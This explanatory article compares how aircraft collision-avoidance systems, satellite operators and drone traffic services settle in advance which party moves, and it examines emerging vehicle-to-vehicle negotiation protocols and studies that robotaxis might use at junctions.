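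In flight, the computer estimates the current situation, looks up the penalty for each possible order in a table and selects the order with the lowest penalty. Its measurements are uncertain, so it combines several nearby entries, weighting each by how likely it is to match the true situation. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the algorithms as based on machine learning. But engineers fix the table before the aircraft flies, and the system does not learn in the air.

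ACAS X has to work with the TCAS units that airliners already carry, so it uses the same "do not pass above" and "do not pass below" restrictions. A restriction from another aircraft rules out the table's orders in the forbidden direction. The aircraft with the lower address still has priority in reversals, although ACAS X gives the other aircraft slightly more freedom before that aircraft has received a restriction. ACAS X accepts but ignores the commands that ground stations send to change the sensitivity of TCAS, so the stations need no changes. It also receives the satellite navigation positions that aircraft broadcast, but may base an order on them only after checking them against transponder replies.

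In the simulations that ICAO relied on, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, reduced the probability of a near collision by about 20% compared with TCAS 7.1. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa issued 65% fewer alerts. The standard has existed since 2018, but by January 2026 no airline was using it. Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment that Europe had not accepted. Europe accepted ACAS Xa only in March 2025, and no rule requires airlines to switch to it.

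Other versions are for helicopters (ACAS Xr, still in development) and unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu). An unmanned aircraft may lose contact with its remote pilot, so ACAS Xu can fly its orders automatically, and it can order turns as well as climbs and descents. The FAA instructs pilots in its booklet to disconnect the autopilot and fly the order by hand, but some Airbus airliners have an autopilot mode that flies it automatically. In the encounter above, an automatic response would add about 125 feet to A's climb by removing the pilot's five-second delay. It would also remove the chance that a pilot moves the wrong way, as at Überlingen.

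### The altitude below which TCAS gives no orders

TCAS stops issuing orders near the ground, below 900 feet for a descending aircraft and 1,100 feet for a climbing one. Aircraft near a runway are often close together for good reasons. According to the NTSB, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off used to trigger orders in aircraft that were landing. Newer transponders could report whether an aircraft was on the ground, making it possible to reduce these false alarms, but nobody lowered the limits.

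On 29 January 2025, a regional airliner on final approach to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter at about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The airliner's TCAS had given the "Traffic, traffic" warning about 20 seconds before the collision. The airliner's pilots had learned not to manoeuvre on a warning alone, and they were busy lining up with the runway at night. TCAS would normally have gone on to order a manoeuvre, but it did not because the airliner was below 900 feet. The NTSB concluded that the system had worked as designed but that the design was ineffective in this situation.

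The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system, so the two aircraft could not have coordinated even without the limit. But the helicopter's transponder was on, and TCAS can instruct the pilots of its own aircraft to avoid any other aircraft that reports its altitude. Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with different equipment, running each version at least 100 times with different measurement errors.

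| Simulated equipment | Fall in the risk of a near collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II in the airliner, with orders down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the airliner, with orders down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| Draft version of ACAS Xr in the helicopter, airliner's TCAS unchanged | More than 50% |

With its present limit, ACAS Xa would have warned the crew about 8 seconds sooner but still given no order. The simulations assumed that pilots obeyed each order within five seconds. They also covered only this accident, so they do not show how many false orders a lower limit would cause at other airports. A needless climb during landing carries its own risks. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit is feasible before requiring it. It attached no such condition to its recommendation that aircraft now required to carry TCAS switch to ACAS X.

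The NTSB found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to the runway's approach path and had not acted on evidence of the danger. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude over the river's eastern shore could pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. Several protections had failed at once, and the NTSB did not blame the collision mainly on TCAS, which is a last resort.

Congress has not yet settled its response. In April, the House passed the ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10 (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026). The bill would direct the FAA towards rules on ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xr for helicopters (AVweb, *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week*, 2026). In November, House and Senate lawmakers agreed to require aircraft to receive other aircraft's position broadcasts, but they were still negotiating the military provisions (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on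 ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). Senator Jerry Moran said it would not be a shock if the debate ran into 2027 (Daleo, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*, 2026).

### What roads lack

The most obvious difference between aircraft and cars is compulsory equipment. Nearly every airliner carries a compatible system, and most other aircraft carry a transponder. The Waymo car and the Tesla have no known equivalent. Cars could adopt such a system gradually, as aircraft did, if it gave some benefit before every car had it. The collision-avoidance devices of the early 1970s did not offer that early benefit.

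Aviation also has one standard, which specifies the software in great detail. In 2009, two written forms of the version 7.1 logic differed slightly in a single scenario with more than two aircraft, and this delayed its approval. Waymo and Tesla would not need to standardize their software in such detail. TCAS and ACAS X choose their orders by different methods but can still coordinate because they share the messages and the priority rule. Two firms could keep their planners secret if they agreed on a few restrictions, such as "do not enter before me", and on a number to compare when both cars claim priority. Someone would have to keep the numbers reliable. The helicopter in the Washington accident, for example, had a transponder that had intermittently switched between its assigned address and a wrong one since at least October 2023.

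TCAS also has few options to choose from and plenty of space. Its designers planned for at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. When there are several threats at once, TCAS looks for a single order that avoids them all, though it may not achieve the full gap from each. A busy junction has more than 24 road users within 50 metres, some of them on foot, and a car that swerves away from one may hit another. Cars also have far less time to react, although unlike airliners they can stop. In the five seconds that TCAS allows a pilot to react, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 70 metres.

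Finally, one laboratory could simulate both sides of every encounter because it had the complete logic, whereas Waymo and Tesla keep theirs secret. Aviation authorities also collect data on close encounters that end safely, and road regulators have no comparable record. TCAS sends its orders to ground stations, and by March 2009 the FAA had monitoring systems working in four US cities, with 20 sites planned. European specialists identified the weakness in version 7.0 partly by analysing encounters that had ended safely.

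## Settling in advance who moves: satellites and drones

Within seconds of detecting a danger, TCAS settles which aircraft climbs. Satellite operators often learn of a close approach days ahead, so they have time to agree on who moves. An arrangement works if exactly one party has the duty to move out of the way and both know which one. The other party must then keep to its announced path, because the first plans its manoeuvre around that path.

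### When both satellites dodge

Suppose satellites A and B, run by different firms, will cross at the same height in 48 minutes, half an orbit from now. Adding 14 centimetres per second to a satellite's speed raises it by about 500 metres half an orbit later. Each satellite's software plans as if the other will stay on its present path. Each program is also set to favour climbing, because thin air slowly drags satellites down and a climb regains some of the lost height.

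| Satellite A | Satellite B | Vertical gap when they cross |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | 0 m |
| Climbs | Stays | 500 m |
| Stays | Climbs | 500 m |
| Climbs | Climbs | 0 m |

If both satellites climb, they use fuel and end up back on a collision course. Two cars could detect such a mistake within a tenth of a second and brake. Satellites can't stop, and if their operators exchange trajectories only every few hours, neither operator will learn of the other's manoeuvre in time.

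Hejduk, Miller and colleagues (2023) warn in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that even if A has the duty to dodge, a routine correction to B's orbit at the same time could still steer the two into each other. They compare the danger to the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, but Cosmos 2251 had been dead for years and could not have dodged.

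A better example is the pass on 1 July 2021 between China's space station and Starlink-1095, an internet satellite that SpaceX was lowering for disposal. China told the UN that the station had moved to avoid the satellite. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell found in public orbital data that the satellite also appeared to make a small avoidance burn at about the same time, according to The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022). The two sides had apparently not spoken beforehand, so only luck kept the manoeuvres from cancelling each other out. China said that it emailed the US side after this pass and another in October and got no reply. The US government said it knew of no attempt to contact it and had judged the risk too low for a warning.

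### From a predicted pass to a manoeuvre

Many operators learn of a close approach from the 19th Space Defense Squadron, a US military unit. Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, describe the procedure:

1. The operator sends the squadron a file with the satellite's predicted path, its planned manoeuvres and the uncertainty in its position.
2. Every eight hours, the squadron compares the path with those of all the objects it tracks, typically for the week ahead. It puts an imaginary box around each object and looks for boxes that touch.
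3. For each match, the operator receives both objects' expected positions, speeds and uncertainties at the closest approach.
4. The operator calculates the probability of a collision. Most act if it exceeds 1 in 10,000.
5. The operator submits the planned manoeuvre for screening too, in case it creates a new danger.

An operator should allow 16 hours for this, in case it misses one screening and has to wait for the next. The probability in step 4 is also only an estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) points out that two analysts can identify the same close approach and disagree about how dangerous it is. One operator may therefore think a satellite has to move while the other thinks neither does.

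Starlink satellites carry out the later steps on board. Hejduk and colleagues explain that the squadron screens a very large box around each satellite, so the satellite receives data on everything in its neighbourhood, including objects it would approach only if it moved. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and its path for the next 48 hours. If it will drift out of its assigned slot, it plans a correction. It then checks the path against the screening data and, if the risk is too high, alters the path until it finds a safe one. Only the collision-avoidance software may change the plan for the next 12 hours, or for the next 3 hours if the satellite is climbing or descending. Hejduk and colleagues describe only calculations against fixed limits and mention no machine learning.

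The method works well against debris, which does not change course on purpose. It fails when the other satellite plans in the same way, because both may finalise their manoeuvres after the last screening. Hejduk and colleagues call that situation "simply not resolvable" under the eight-hour system. Other operators need to learn of a manoeuvre before the satellite carries it out. Hejduk and colleagues add that it matters little whether the planning computer is on the satellite or on the ground, as long as satellite and ground are in constant contact.

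### SpaceX usually moves

SpaceX reports its avoidance manoeuvres to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses its satellites. Altagrove's *SpaceX* gives the 2025 figures, and the latest are in SpaceX (2026), a filing of 1 July.

| Six months to | Avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | 144,404 |
| 30 November 2025 | 148,696 |
| 31 May 2026 | 207,152 |

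The latest total is 39% higher than the one before and averages one manoeuvre every 76 seconds. Newer satellites each moved about 46 times a year, and first-generation ones about 36 times. Few of these were near misses, because SpaceX moves a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a limit more than 300 times stricter than the usual one. It also applies a minimum distance. The ten objects that caused the most manoeuvres were all other operators' satellites.

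Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham estimated that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and he expects SpaceX to have made a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027 (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). On those figures, the chance of at least one collision would be 63%. That is probably too high, since a remaining risk of one in a million would itself trigger another manoeuvre. With a risk of 3 in 10 million per manoeuvre, the chance would be about 26%. Both results rest on predictions that Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an international association for space safety, considers highly inaccurate because air drag changes with space weather. He thinks satellites often dodge objects that would have missed them anyway.

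SpaceX makes almost all of the manoeuvres to avoid collisions between Starlink and other operators' satellites. Outside special agreements, other operators moved their satellites for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest six months. Under its agreement with NASA, SpaceX is always responsible for moving, and NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the announced path. When another operator's satellite passes through the heights where Starlink operates, that operator is usually responsible for moving while the pass is still far off, and SpaceX takes over nearer the time. SpaceX can then still move if the other operator fails to act, and the operators do not have to discuss each case.

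SpaceX's habit of moving works as a convention because no other fleet of that size does the same. If a second large fleet also moved automatically, its satellites and SpaceX's would be in the position of A and B. Amazon and the Chinese operator of Thousand Sails are building large fleets. Lewis proposes keeping such fleets at separate altitudes so that they have no encounters to settle, but the first firm to occupy an altitude would then shut the others out.

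### Aeolus and the 200-metre pass

On 2 September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) had to move its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of SpaceX's Starlink 44. ESA and SpaceX had exchanged emails on 28 August, when the probability of a collision was about 1 in 45,000, and SpaceX had no plans to move its satellite. The estimate later rose above 1 in 1,000, more than ten times ESA's threshold for a manoeuvre. SpaceX said afterwards that a fault in its paging system had kept its on-call operator from seeing the later messages. ESA raised Aeolus by about 350 metres, half an orbit before the pass.

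ESA at least knew from the earlier emails that Starlink 44 would stay on its path, so it knew that it had to act. But SpaceX had based its answer on an estimate that was soon out of date. If SpaceX had received the new estimate and moved its satellite without telling ESA, both satellites might have dodged.

In one case in December 2025, nobody had settled in advance which satellite should move. A Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket, operated by CAS Space, had released nine satellites. About two days later, according to SpaceX, one of them passed 200 metres from Starlink-6079 at an altitude of 560 km. Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink engineering, wrote that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with satellites already in orbit (Wall, 2025, *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*).

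CAS Space replied that it always chooses its launch times to avoid known satellites and debris, and that this is mandatory. In a second post, it said the incident, if confirmed, had happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, long after the launch mission had ended. Ma's *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach* reports that any further coordination would therefore have been up to the satellites' operators. Emposat, a Chinese company that provided tracking and control for nearly all of the nine satellites, questioned the distance. Its vice-president, Cao Meng, said the US observes Chinese satellites from outside and may not measure them accurately.

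The two accounts conflict only on the distance. CAS Space could have checked its launch properly and still left a period in which nobody was responsible. Launch checks end early, and the squadron then takes between a day and several weeks to catalogue the new satellites. SpaceX releases its satellites at about 300 km, where there is little traffic, and shares their paths as soon as it can. No binding international rule requires other operators to do the same.

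SpaceX's July filing lists 22 events in which a Starlink satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. Three, probably including the 200-metre pass, involved satellites from the December launch, and two involved satellites from other launches. SpaceX attributes twelve to inconsistent radar tracking, three to an outage of the squadron's website, and two to satellites whose operators supplied poor trajectories or none. It attributes none to two satellites dodging into each other.

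### Starling 1.5

In 2024, NASA and SpaceX tested a way of deciding which of two automated satellite fleets should move to avoid a collision. NASA's Starling mission consists of four small satellites that plan their own manoeuvres. According to SpaceNews, NASA first intended to fly them at 555 km, among the Starlink satellites, and then moved them 10 km higher. The two fleets were still close enough to need to coordinate, so NASA extended the mission with an experiment called Starling 1.5. The start was delayed from January to May because one Starling satellite kept needing software reboots.

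The experiment used a central computer, the hub, that both operators could reach. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each operator submitted its satellites' planned trajectories. It could mark a trajectory as an idea to test, as a plan to adopt if the screening found no danger, or as a firm intention.
2. The hub compared each new trajectory with all the others. It was designed to return the results in less than a minute instead of up to eight hours.
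3. If two satellites would pass too close, the hub put the case on a list that both operators could read. Each case began as "none", meaning that nobody had taken the duty to move. Either operator could then claim the duty or refuse it.
4. The operator that claimed it submitted a new trajectory, which had to remove the danger without creating another.
5. Its satellite flew the manoeuvre, and the other satellite was supposed to keep to its path.

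NASA reports that Starling used SpaceX's screening service to accept responsibility for moving, then planned and flew the manoeuvre autonomously, which resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite. The tests were designed to use cases well below the usual danger level, with people ready to stop the automation. NASA's account gives no success rate. It is also unclear how the system would perform if each operator wanted the other to move, because Starling accepted responsibility in the case NASA describes.

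The designers considered a stricter system in which the hub would reject any trajectory that created a danger, so that whoever submitted last would have to move. They dropped it because it would penalise operators that update their trajectories often, and an operator could avoid having to move by updating rarely. They also rejected having the hub decide by rule who must move, because firms would have had to disclose private details about their satellites, and countries such as Russia and China were unlikely to accept one authority's rules.

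Operators can exploit the voluntary list by waiting. If one must commit to a manoeuvre 24 hours before a pass and the other only 12 hours before, the second can wait until the first has to claim the duty to move. Hejduk and colleagues propose that the licensing authorities set guidance and check the hub's records afterwards. TCAS could not work that way, because two aircraft 25 seconds apart need a tie-break that takes effect at once.

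### A service run by the largest operator

SpaceX now runs the screening service itself. It is free, and results are typically ready in less than a minute, according to Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*. SpaceX has added Stargaze, a tracking system that uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras its satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands 'Stargaze' Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened Stargaze to outside operators on 25 August 2026.

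Starlink's *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite was due to pass another operator's satellite at a distance of about 9,000 metres. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, and the expected distance fell to about 60 metres. The Stargaze system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX says the manoeuvre might have failed if it had needed human approval, although a person could have approved it in the four hours that remained.

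In six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches that occurred within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Only about half of the other operators of manoeuvring satellites shared their flight paths.

SpaceX has more than 11,000 of the roughly 16,000 working satellites, so it is involved in many of the close approaches that its own service records. It also receives its competitors' plans. Because the design is voluntary, SpaceX cannot order a competitor to move, which limits its power over any single encounter. But an operator that came to rely on results within a minute would have trouble if SpaceX changed the terms or the service failed. Some operators also don't want to deal with a private company, and the UN's space office has acted as a go-between for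 them, according to Altagrove.

The squadron's own service is the obvious public alternative, but its eight-hour cycle is too slow for two automated fleets, and its website also has outages. The US Department of Commerce is building a civilian system, TraCSS, which is also free to use. Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026) reports that in August TraCSS had 70 major users and covered more than 11,345 satellites. SpaceX had joined as a test user (Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*), so most of those satellites are probably Starlink's. The European Union has a similar service for its members' operators. Newman and Hejduk expected that the Commerce Department could take over SpaceX's hub, and suggested that a single hub might be based in a neutral country. A public operator would remove the conflict of interest,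 but it would still need SpaceX's data to be useful.

### Drones that reserve their airspace

The first design of the Starling hub reused Freddie, software NASA had developed to keep drones apart. Drones from competing delivery firms may cross the same neighbourhood within seconds of each other, but their operators can settle most conflicts before take-off.

Drone services that follow ASTM International's F3548 standard settle in advance who moves by reserving flight volumes. A volume is a block of air that a drone will occupy for a limited time, and a route is a chain of volumes. Suppose Wing has reserved a block above a street from 12:03:00 to 12:03:40, and its competitor Zipline then plans a flight that would enter the block at 12:03:20. Zipline's service detects the overlap and either delays the flight by at least 20 seconds or chooses another route or height.

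Each firm can run its own traffic service or buy one. A shared index records which services have flights in an area but not the flights' details, which the services request from one another directly. To register a new flight, a service must prove that it holds the latest version of every plan nearby. If one of those plans has changed, the index rejects the registration and the service has to check again. This prevents two services from finding the same block free and both reserving it. Several organisations can run synchronised copies of the index, so no single firm has to control it, unlike SpaceX's hub.

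When flights have equal priority, the first to reserve a block of airspace normally keeps it. The designers of the Starling hub rejected a similar rule, but it suits drones better than satellites. A satellite must keep flying and updating its trajectory for years, while a delivery flight lasts minutes and a drone without a free route can wait on the ground. A firm could still abuse the rule by reserving more airspace than it needs.

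Reservations protect drones only from other flights in the system, not from crewed aircraft, hobby drones, birds or cranes. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Even within the system, if a drone leaves its reserved volumes, its service must alert the other services, but a nearby drone may have only seconds to react. Drones also need on-board sensors and software to avoid collisions, much as larger aircraft use ACAS X.

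Ordinary US rules for commercial drones require the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone, so delivery firms have needed special permission to fly farther. In July 2024 the FAA allowed Wing and Zipline to fly beyond sight in shared airspace around Dallas, using traffic services to keep their flights apart.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, up to 400 feet above the ground. Operators would have to resolve conflicts with other drones before take-off and monitor whether each drone keeps to its plan, either themselves or through a service provider certified by the FAA. Drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but in many places would have priority over those that do not. Private pilots' groups objected because many small aircraft lack the equipment to broadcast. A final rule may differ from the proposal.

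## Messages, negotiation and trust between vehicles

Drone operators can reserve airspace before take-off because they know the route in advance. A robotaxi's software cannot predict minutes ahead which cars it will meet at a junction, so a Waymo car and a Tesla would have to agree by radio in the last few seconds on which goes first. Both firms' cars would need to use the same negotiation procedure, and each firm would need reason to trust the other's messages.

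### Four classes of cooperation

The engineering body SAE International sorts messages between vehicles by how much cooperation they involve. The current version of its standard, J3216, is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). FAME, an EU-funded project that keeps a glossary of connected driving, labels the classes A to D in *CDA cooperation classes* (2024).

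| Class | What the messages contain | At the Austin junction |
|---|---|---|
| A, status-sharing | The sender's position and speed, and what its sensors detect | The Tesla reports that it is 40 m away at 50 km/h |
| B, intent-sharing | The sender's planned path | The Tesla reports that it will cross in 2.9 seconds |
| C, agreement-seeking | A proposal for a joint plan, and an answer | The Waymo car asks to cross first, and the Tesla accepts |
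| D, prescriptive | An order that the receiver follows | A roadside unit orders the Tesla to wait |

A car that receives another car's planned path does not have to act on it. According to FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024), every vehicle must also drive competently whatever the others do. In Class C, the cars plan together. Class D relies on an earlier understanding that certain vehicles will follow certain orders in certain circumstances, according to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), and not on the receiver's willingness at that moment. VSI Labs, a research company that studies automated driving, likewise describes a car that makes its own decisions except in those narrow circumstances.

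A fleet's operations centre may direct only the vehicles under its control, so Waymo could not order a Tesla to wait. A transport authority may be able to direct any relevant vehicle. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) gives an example of roadside equipment directing automated cars as they merge. *CoSafe* (2026) proposes a milder arrangement, in which cars send their planned paths to a roadside computer, which sends safer paths only to the cars whose plans it has flagged as unsafe.

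SAE states that nothing in J3216 suggests automated driving needs cooperation to be safe, and robotaxis already drive millions of miles without it.

### What is in use in 2026

Most equipment on the roads sends class A messages, mainly to human drivers, and some traffic lights also broadcast when they will change. The United States has settled on cellular V2X, a radio technology derived from mobile phones that can also connect vehicles directly, without a base station. New rules from the Federal Communications Commission took effect in February 2025. In January 2026, the road equipment maker Kapsch TrafficCom (2026) announced the first roadside unit certified under these rules.

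In April 2026 Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, chose a system covering 750 intersections, according to its supplier, OmniTrust (2026). Its first uses are giving authorised vehicles priority at traffic lights and warning drivers and road workers. Federal programme sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah had completed two of three readiness demonstrations by October, according to MarketsandMarkets' *V2X Market worth $4.05 billion by 2035* (2026).

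The measured benefits also come from human drivers. Jalopnik's *The Technology That Promises To Make Smart Highways A Reality* cites US government data from Cleveland, where bus drivers who received alerts about pedestrians on crosswalks reacted 19% faster. In Tampa, a set of warnings cut conflicts with the vehicle ahead by 9%. Automated cars appear mostly in demonstrations. Kapsch TrafficCom announced one for February 2026 in which a driverless-capable test car from the supplier Valeo would pay a toll by radio and brake for a dummy pedestrian at a blind corner. The car would exchange messages with a roadside unit rather than with another firm's car.

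According to Shivam's *V2X explained*, Europe has relied mainly on an older short-range radio derived from Wi-Fi, although its rules allow both kinds. A car with only one kind of radio cannot receive messages from the other. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes Europe's standard messages for a vehicle's status and for hazards. Standards for messages that vehicles use to agree on manoeuvres are less advanced. SAE published its standard, J3186, in March 2023, but the European equivalent was still a draft in January 2025, according to the references in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026).

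The market research firm MarketsandMarkets reports that a national programme linking vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud is speeding up the use of cellular V2X in China. It also reports that India has drafted rules that would require most types of vehicle to carry vehicle-to-vehicle radios from October 2028. Such a rule would bring roads closer to aviation, where nearly every aircraft a TCAS unit encounters can reply to its signals.

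There is no public evidence that robotaxi firms exchange such messages with each other. 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), published on a Chinese technology site, reports that cars of different brands cannot communicate in any way and must rely on their own sensors. The article is about the October stand-off between a Waymo car, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab in a narrow Austin street with parked cars on both sides.

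*誰會讓路？*, in the Chinese-language World Journal (世界新聞網), describes the video. The Cybercab was stuck behind parked cars, and the Waymo car had taken the open lane when the Zoox came the other way. The Zoox reversed bit by bit until a parked car blocked it. The Waymo car kept edging after it, although there seemed to be room to pass. In 快科技's version, the Cybercab reversed instead. The video ends before the cars get free. In both versions one car tried to make room and another failed to use it, so the cars were probably not stuck simply because all three were waiting. A message giving the reversing car's plan might have been enough to free them.

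### One negotiation, message by message

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, describe a procedure for class C cooperation that follows the SAE and European standards. The team, from a Spanish university and Toyota's US research arm, designed it for lane changes on a motorway, where one car needs another to open a gap. It works as follows:

1. Every car broadcasts the path it plans for the next few seconds, at least once a second.
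2. A car that needs help, called the host, picks a partner and sends it a request every 100 ms. The request identifies both cars and the manoeuvre, and gives the start time and intended finish.
3. A partner that accepts sends a response every 100 ms. A partner that declines simply sends its next ordinary message promptly, and the host treats that as a refusal.
4. When the host receives an acceptance, it sends a confirmation. The partner begins to act only after receiving one.
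5. While they carry out the manoeuvre, both cars send a message every 100 ms to show that the agreement still holds.

The host gives up if it has no agreement within 500 ms. The whole manoeuvre may take at most eight seconds, after which both cars go back to broadcasting their plans.

In the motorway version, the partner brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its lower speed, which opens about 9 metres of extra room in five seconds. If the car just behind the gap cannot help, the host may ask the one behind that. In simulated traffic, 70 to 80% of the agreements were with the nearest car and nearly all the rest were with the second. Allowing the host to ask the second car raised the number of successful lane changes without lowering the success rate.

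The researchers say the same logic applies at junctions. Suppose the Waymo car and the Tesla are both travelling at 50 km/h, each 40 metres from the point where their paths cross, and the Waymo car sends a request to go first.

| Time | What happens | Distance to the crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The Waymo car sends its request | 40.0 m |
| 0.1 s | The Tesla accepts | 38.6 m |
| 0.2 s | The Waymo car confirms, and the Tesla starts to slow | 37.2 m |
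| 0.5 s | The negotiation would end without an agreement | 33.1 m |
| 1.8 s | Last moment at which a car could still decide to stop | 15.2 m |

If the Tesla brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it is still about 8 metres from the crossing point when the Waymo car clears it, so neither car has to stop. If the Tesla declined, both cars would still have more than a second to coordinate by watching each other.

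The 500 ms limit would be too long at shorter range. From 20 metres, each car has only about 0.35 seconds before it must decide to stop, so a junction version would have to vary the limit with distance.

The motorway study also kept active negotiations at least 400 metres apart so that they could not interfere. A city centre has many junctions within that distance, and several pairs of cars may need to negotiate at a single junction.

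### When a message gets lost

If a passing lorry blocks the radio signal for half a second, all five requests that the Waymo car sends before the limit are lost. This makes losing all five more likely than it would be if the losses were independent. For example, if each message had a 10% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all five independently would be 1 in 100,000.

If no request arrives, the cars have no agreement. On a motorway this does no harm, because the host stays in its lane. At a junction the cars are still heading for the same point, so they have to rely on their sensors. If the Tesla's acceptance gets lost, the only effect is a delay, because the Tesla does not slow down until it receives a confirmation.

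A lost confirmation is more dangerous. The Waymo car has received the Tesla's acceptance and expects the Tesla to give way, but the Tesla has received no confirmation and keeps its speed. The team's companion paper, *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026), specifies that the Tesla goes back to broadcasting its planned path when the time limit passes, and that the Waymo car abandons the manoeuvre when it receives that broadcast.

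However, the broadcast may come up to a second after the Tesla's last message. With a 500 ms limit on the negotiation, it could reach the Waymo car 1.5 seconds after the first request, when the car is 19 metres from the crossing point and has about 0.3 seconds left to decide to stop. The companion paper allows a full second for the negotiation, so the broadcast could arrive after two seconds, when the Waymo car can no longer stop.

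Extra confirmations would not remove the problem, because whichever car sends the last message cannot know whether it arrived (the two generals' problem). The protocol instead guards against this by having the host change lanes only after it detects a large enough gap. The equivalent rule at the junction is that the Waymo car must measure the Tesla slowing down before the Waymo passes the last point at which it can stop. Braking at 3 m/s², the Tesla slows by 1.5 m/s in half a second, which radar should detect.

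Both cars may also request at the same moment to go first. Under the team's rules, a host treats any message other than an acceptance as a refusal, so each car would treat the other's request as a refusal. If both retried after the same delay, the conflict would repeat. A tie-break rule would settle it, for example by comparing the identifiers that the messages already carry, as TCAS compares aircraft addresses.

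An agreement can also become useless after the cars make it. The companion paper adds a cancellation message, which the host repeats every 100 ms until the partner returns to normal broadcasting. In simulations, this halved the average time cars spent in unsuccessful agreements. On a motorway, the partner can stop slowing down as soon as it receives the cancellation, but at a junction it would first have to check that the other car was not already in its way.

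SAE's standard describes cancellation only in outline and leaves implementers to decide when a car should cancel. Neither that standard nor the European draft specifies how a car should choose its partner. Two firms could therefore both follow the standard and still build cars that negotiate badly with each other. If the Waymo car cancelled its requests after 500 ms and the Tesla usually took 600 ms to answer, most of those requests would fail.

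### What messages have achieved in tests

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) measured how much messages help cars that learned to drive by trial and reward. They trained the driving software in a simulator and then ran it on one-tenth-scale model cars. The cars sent one another their positions and speeds over Wi-Fi five times a second. A separate safety filter checked each command, changed it as little as possible if it was unsafe, and stopped the car if no safe action existed.

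In dense traffic, the filter overrode an average of 18.7% of commands when the cars had no messages and 11.4% when they did. The cars' software chose fewer unsafe actions because it had information about neighbouring cars. On a miniature three-lane road, cars without messages had one collision in the setting with one obstacle and one in the setting with two. Comparable cars with messages had none, and the cars without messages took 7 to 9% longer. A difference of one collision per setting is too small to prove much by itself.

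The filter mattered far more than the messages. In simulated tests with the same communication delay, a version with messages but no filter had 42 collisions, while a similar version with the filter had 2. This supports treating messages as an addition to a car that can already avoid collisions without them.

Messages in the laboratory took 10 to 20 ms. Smith and colleagues expect 50 to 200 ms on public networks, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 to 2.8 metres in that time. The researchers therefore added random delays during training, and the filter keeps a larger margin because each received position may be out of date. But every car ran software from the same team, and the cars shared their status without negotiating, so the study does not show how cars from different firms, such as a Waymo and a Tesla, would coordinate.

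Cars can also negotiate their whole paths. In *Robust Real-Time Coordination of CAVs*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat a junction without traffic lights as a single mathematical problem of keeping the cars apart while delaying them as little as possible. Each car solves its own part, sends its proposed path to the others and adjusts it after receiving theirs. The method produces a usable plan after any number of rounds, so the cars can stop negotiating when time runs out. In simulations it reduced collision rates by up to 41% compared with other methods, and having each car focus on its most critical neighbours cut the computation by a further 15%. The team also tested it on real vehicles with unexpected moving obstacles.

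### Negotiating in words

Fixed message formats cover only the situations their designers thought of. For example, a car that has to reverse out of a narrow street so that two others can pass may have no suitable code for its plan. In *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that cars should communicate with each other in ordinary language, which models that process images and text can read and write.

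One argument for having vehicles exchange messages in words is that the messages are small. A message that a car is slowing for an unsteady cyclist takes less than 100 bytes, while the sensor data behind it would take megabytes. Another argument is that words would work between different firms' cars. Some experimental systems share the internal outputs of their neural networks instead, but a network can misinterpret the outputs of another trained on slightly different data without any obvious error.

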